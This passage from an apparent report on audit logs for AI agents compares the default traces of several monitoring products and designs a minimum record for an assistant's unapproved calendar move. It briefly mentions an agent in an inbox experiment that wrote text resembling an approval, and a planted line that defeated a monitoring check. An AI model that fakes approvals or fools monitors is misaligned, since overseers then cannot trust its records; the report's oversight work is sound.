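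For live products where size or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference in the trace. This is close to what an auditor needs, and it allows separate access rules for the private text. But the conventions had no common format for such a reference and left that as future work. They are also still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and they had no official release as of 21 August.

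Claude Cowork can export events in OpenTelemetry's format. Anthropic's *Monitoring* says the export contains only metadata unless an administrator asks for more. The metadata include a counter that puts events in order, the size of each tool's result, and the source of each permission decision. The source field distinguishes a permanent permission from a temporary one, so in a case like Matt Robb's it could show that the user had ticked "allow always". For Ana's move, the value "config" would suggest that a setting had allowed the edit without prompting her.

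Turning on more detail adds the arguments of each tool call, but Cowork truncates any text longer than 512 characters. No listed field holds the text of a tool's reply, so that would have to come from the Compliance API's session transcripts, if they include it.

Claude Code's traces are off by default. When turned on, they omit prompts, tool inputs and tool content unless someone enables each one. Even then, Anthropic says the traces cover only certain tools, record no content from failed calls, and cut text off at 60 kilobytes. They do record the text's original length, so an auditor can tell when some of it has been cut.

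Other developers chose the opposite default. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, tracing is normally on in the company's toolkit for building agents, and a default trace usually includes tool calls and their outputs. *Data Privacy*, from the monitoring company Sentry, explains that Sentry's agent tracing also collects prompts, tool arguments and results unless the developer turns this off.

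| Software | What a default trace would show of the 09:00:45 read |
|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions | A calendar tool ran |
| Claude Cowork's export, once set up | A calendar tool ran, the size of its reply, and how it got permission |
| Claude Code's traces, once turned on | A tool ran, with its content hidden |
| OpenAI's agent toolkit | Usually the reply, with both meetings |
| Sentry's agent tracing | The reply, with both meetings |

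Two assistants that behave identically could leave very different evidence if their developers picked different monitoring products. An operator should look at a real trace and check how long the product keeps traces before relying on them.

### The record for Ana's move

A useful record can be fairly short. The example below uses invented identifiers and assumes that compaction on 27 February dropped Ana's instruction and that a routine calendar check prompted the move.

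| Field | What it contains for the 09:02:00 move | When to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Move event", request r-118, sent by the main assistant during a routine calendar check | Always |
| Observations | The full 09:00:45 reply: budget review Thu 14:00–15:00, version b1; client call Thu 14:30–15:30, version c1; page 1 of 1 | Always |
| Instructions in force | References to every piece of the context, including system instructions 31, the summary of 27 February and two memories with their sources | Always |
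| Before-image | Budget review Thu 14:00–15:00, version b1 | Always |
| Change | Start moved to Thu 16:00; calendar replied "success", version b2 | Always |
| Approval | Not requested; rule 12 allows calendar edits without asking | Always |
| Software | Exact model version and settings; harness 4.2 | Always |
| Clock offset | Harness less than one second ahead of the calendar | Always |
| Second read | Just before the move: budget review still b1; client call now c2, Fri 10:00 | High stakes |
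| Proof of approval | A signed token that names the approver and the exact action | High stakes |
| Advance record | An entry with an outside time stamp, written before the action | High stakes |
| Wider copy | Everything the action could destroy, such as all the messages in a bulk deletion | High stakes |

High-stakes actions are ones that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions, sent messages and permission changes. Moving a single meeting is not a high-stakes action.

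The harness doesn't always need an extra read to get the before-image, the copy of an event as it stood just before a write. If the calendar accepts a write on the condition that the review is still at version b1, the copy of the review in the 09:00:45 reply was still correct just before the write. That check doesn't show whether the client call had changed.

A second read of both meetings would have shown the call at version c2 and let the harness stop the move, which would have helped Ana more than a good record of the mistake. Rereading two meetings takes one short request, so an operator could reasonably do it every time. Rereading takes much more work when a decision depends on hundreds of emails, which is why it is listed in the table only for high-stakes actions.

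If no approval was requested, the approval field should contain "not requested", because a blank could also mean that the harness failed to fill it in. The field should also include the rule that allowed the action. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each permission decision and enough of the inputs to run the decision again. Ana's auditor could then apply rule 12 to the same request and check whether the harness had followed it. If it had, the developer should fix the rule.

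For high-stakes actions, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) recommends a signature or token that ties the approver's identity to the specific action. A plain-text approval is too easy to fake or misread. In the inbox experiment, for example, the agent itself wrote something that resembled an approval.

The minimum record includes approvals and times because a log without them is hard to use. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which researchers ran existing agent logs through software that checks whether actions happened in a permitted order. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and the software wrongly flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. The harness should also fill in the source of each observation itself. In the same study, a simple check relied on the sources named in tool output, and one planted line of text defeated it in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

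With the full record, an auditor could answer these questions on 9 March or a year later:

| Question about the move | Field that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant see a clash? | Observations | Yes, from 14:30 to 15:00 |
| Was there still a clash when it acted? | Second read | No, the call was on Friday |
| When was the review before the move? | Before-image | Thursday 14:00 |
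| Did the model have Ana's instruction to ask first? | Instructions in force | No, it was not in the context |
| Did the harness ask her? | Approval | No, because rule 12 didn't require it |
| Did the move succeed, and which run made it? | Change and request | Yes, the main assistant |
| Did the read come before the client's update? | Clock offset, with the calendar's log | Yes, by about 45 seconds |
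| What would a developer need to run it again? | Software, observations and instructions | The saved context, and the same model if it is still available |

If the harness had saved only the minimum, the second answer would depend on the calendar's history, which may have expired by the time of the audit.

The instructions field shows that the model didn't have an instruction to ask first, but not that Ana had given one. To show that she had, the operator also has to keep her message of 20 February for at least as long as the record of the move.
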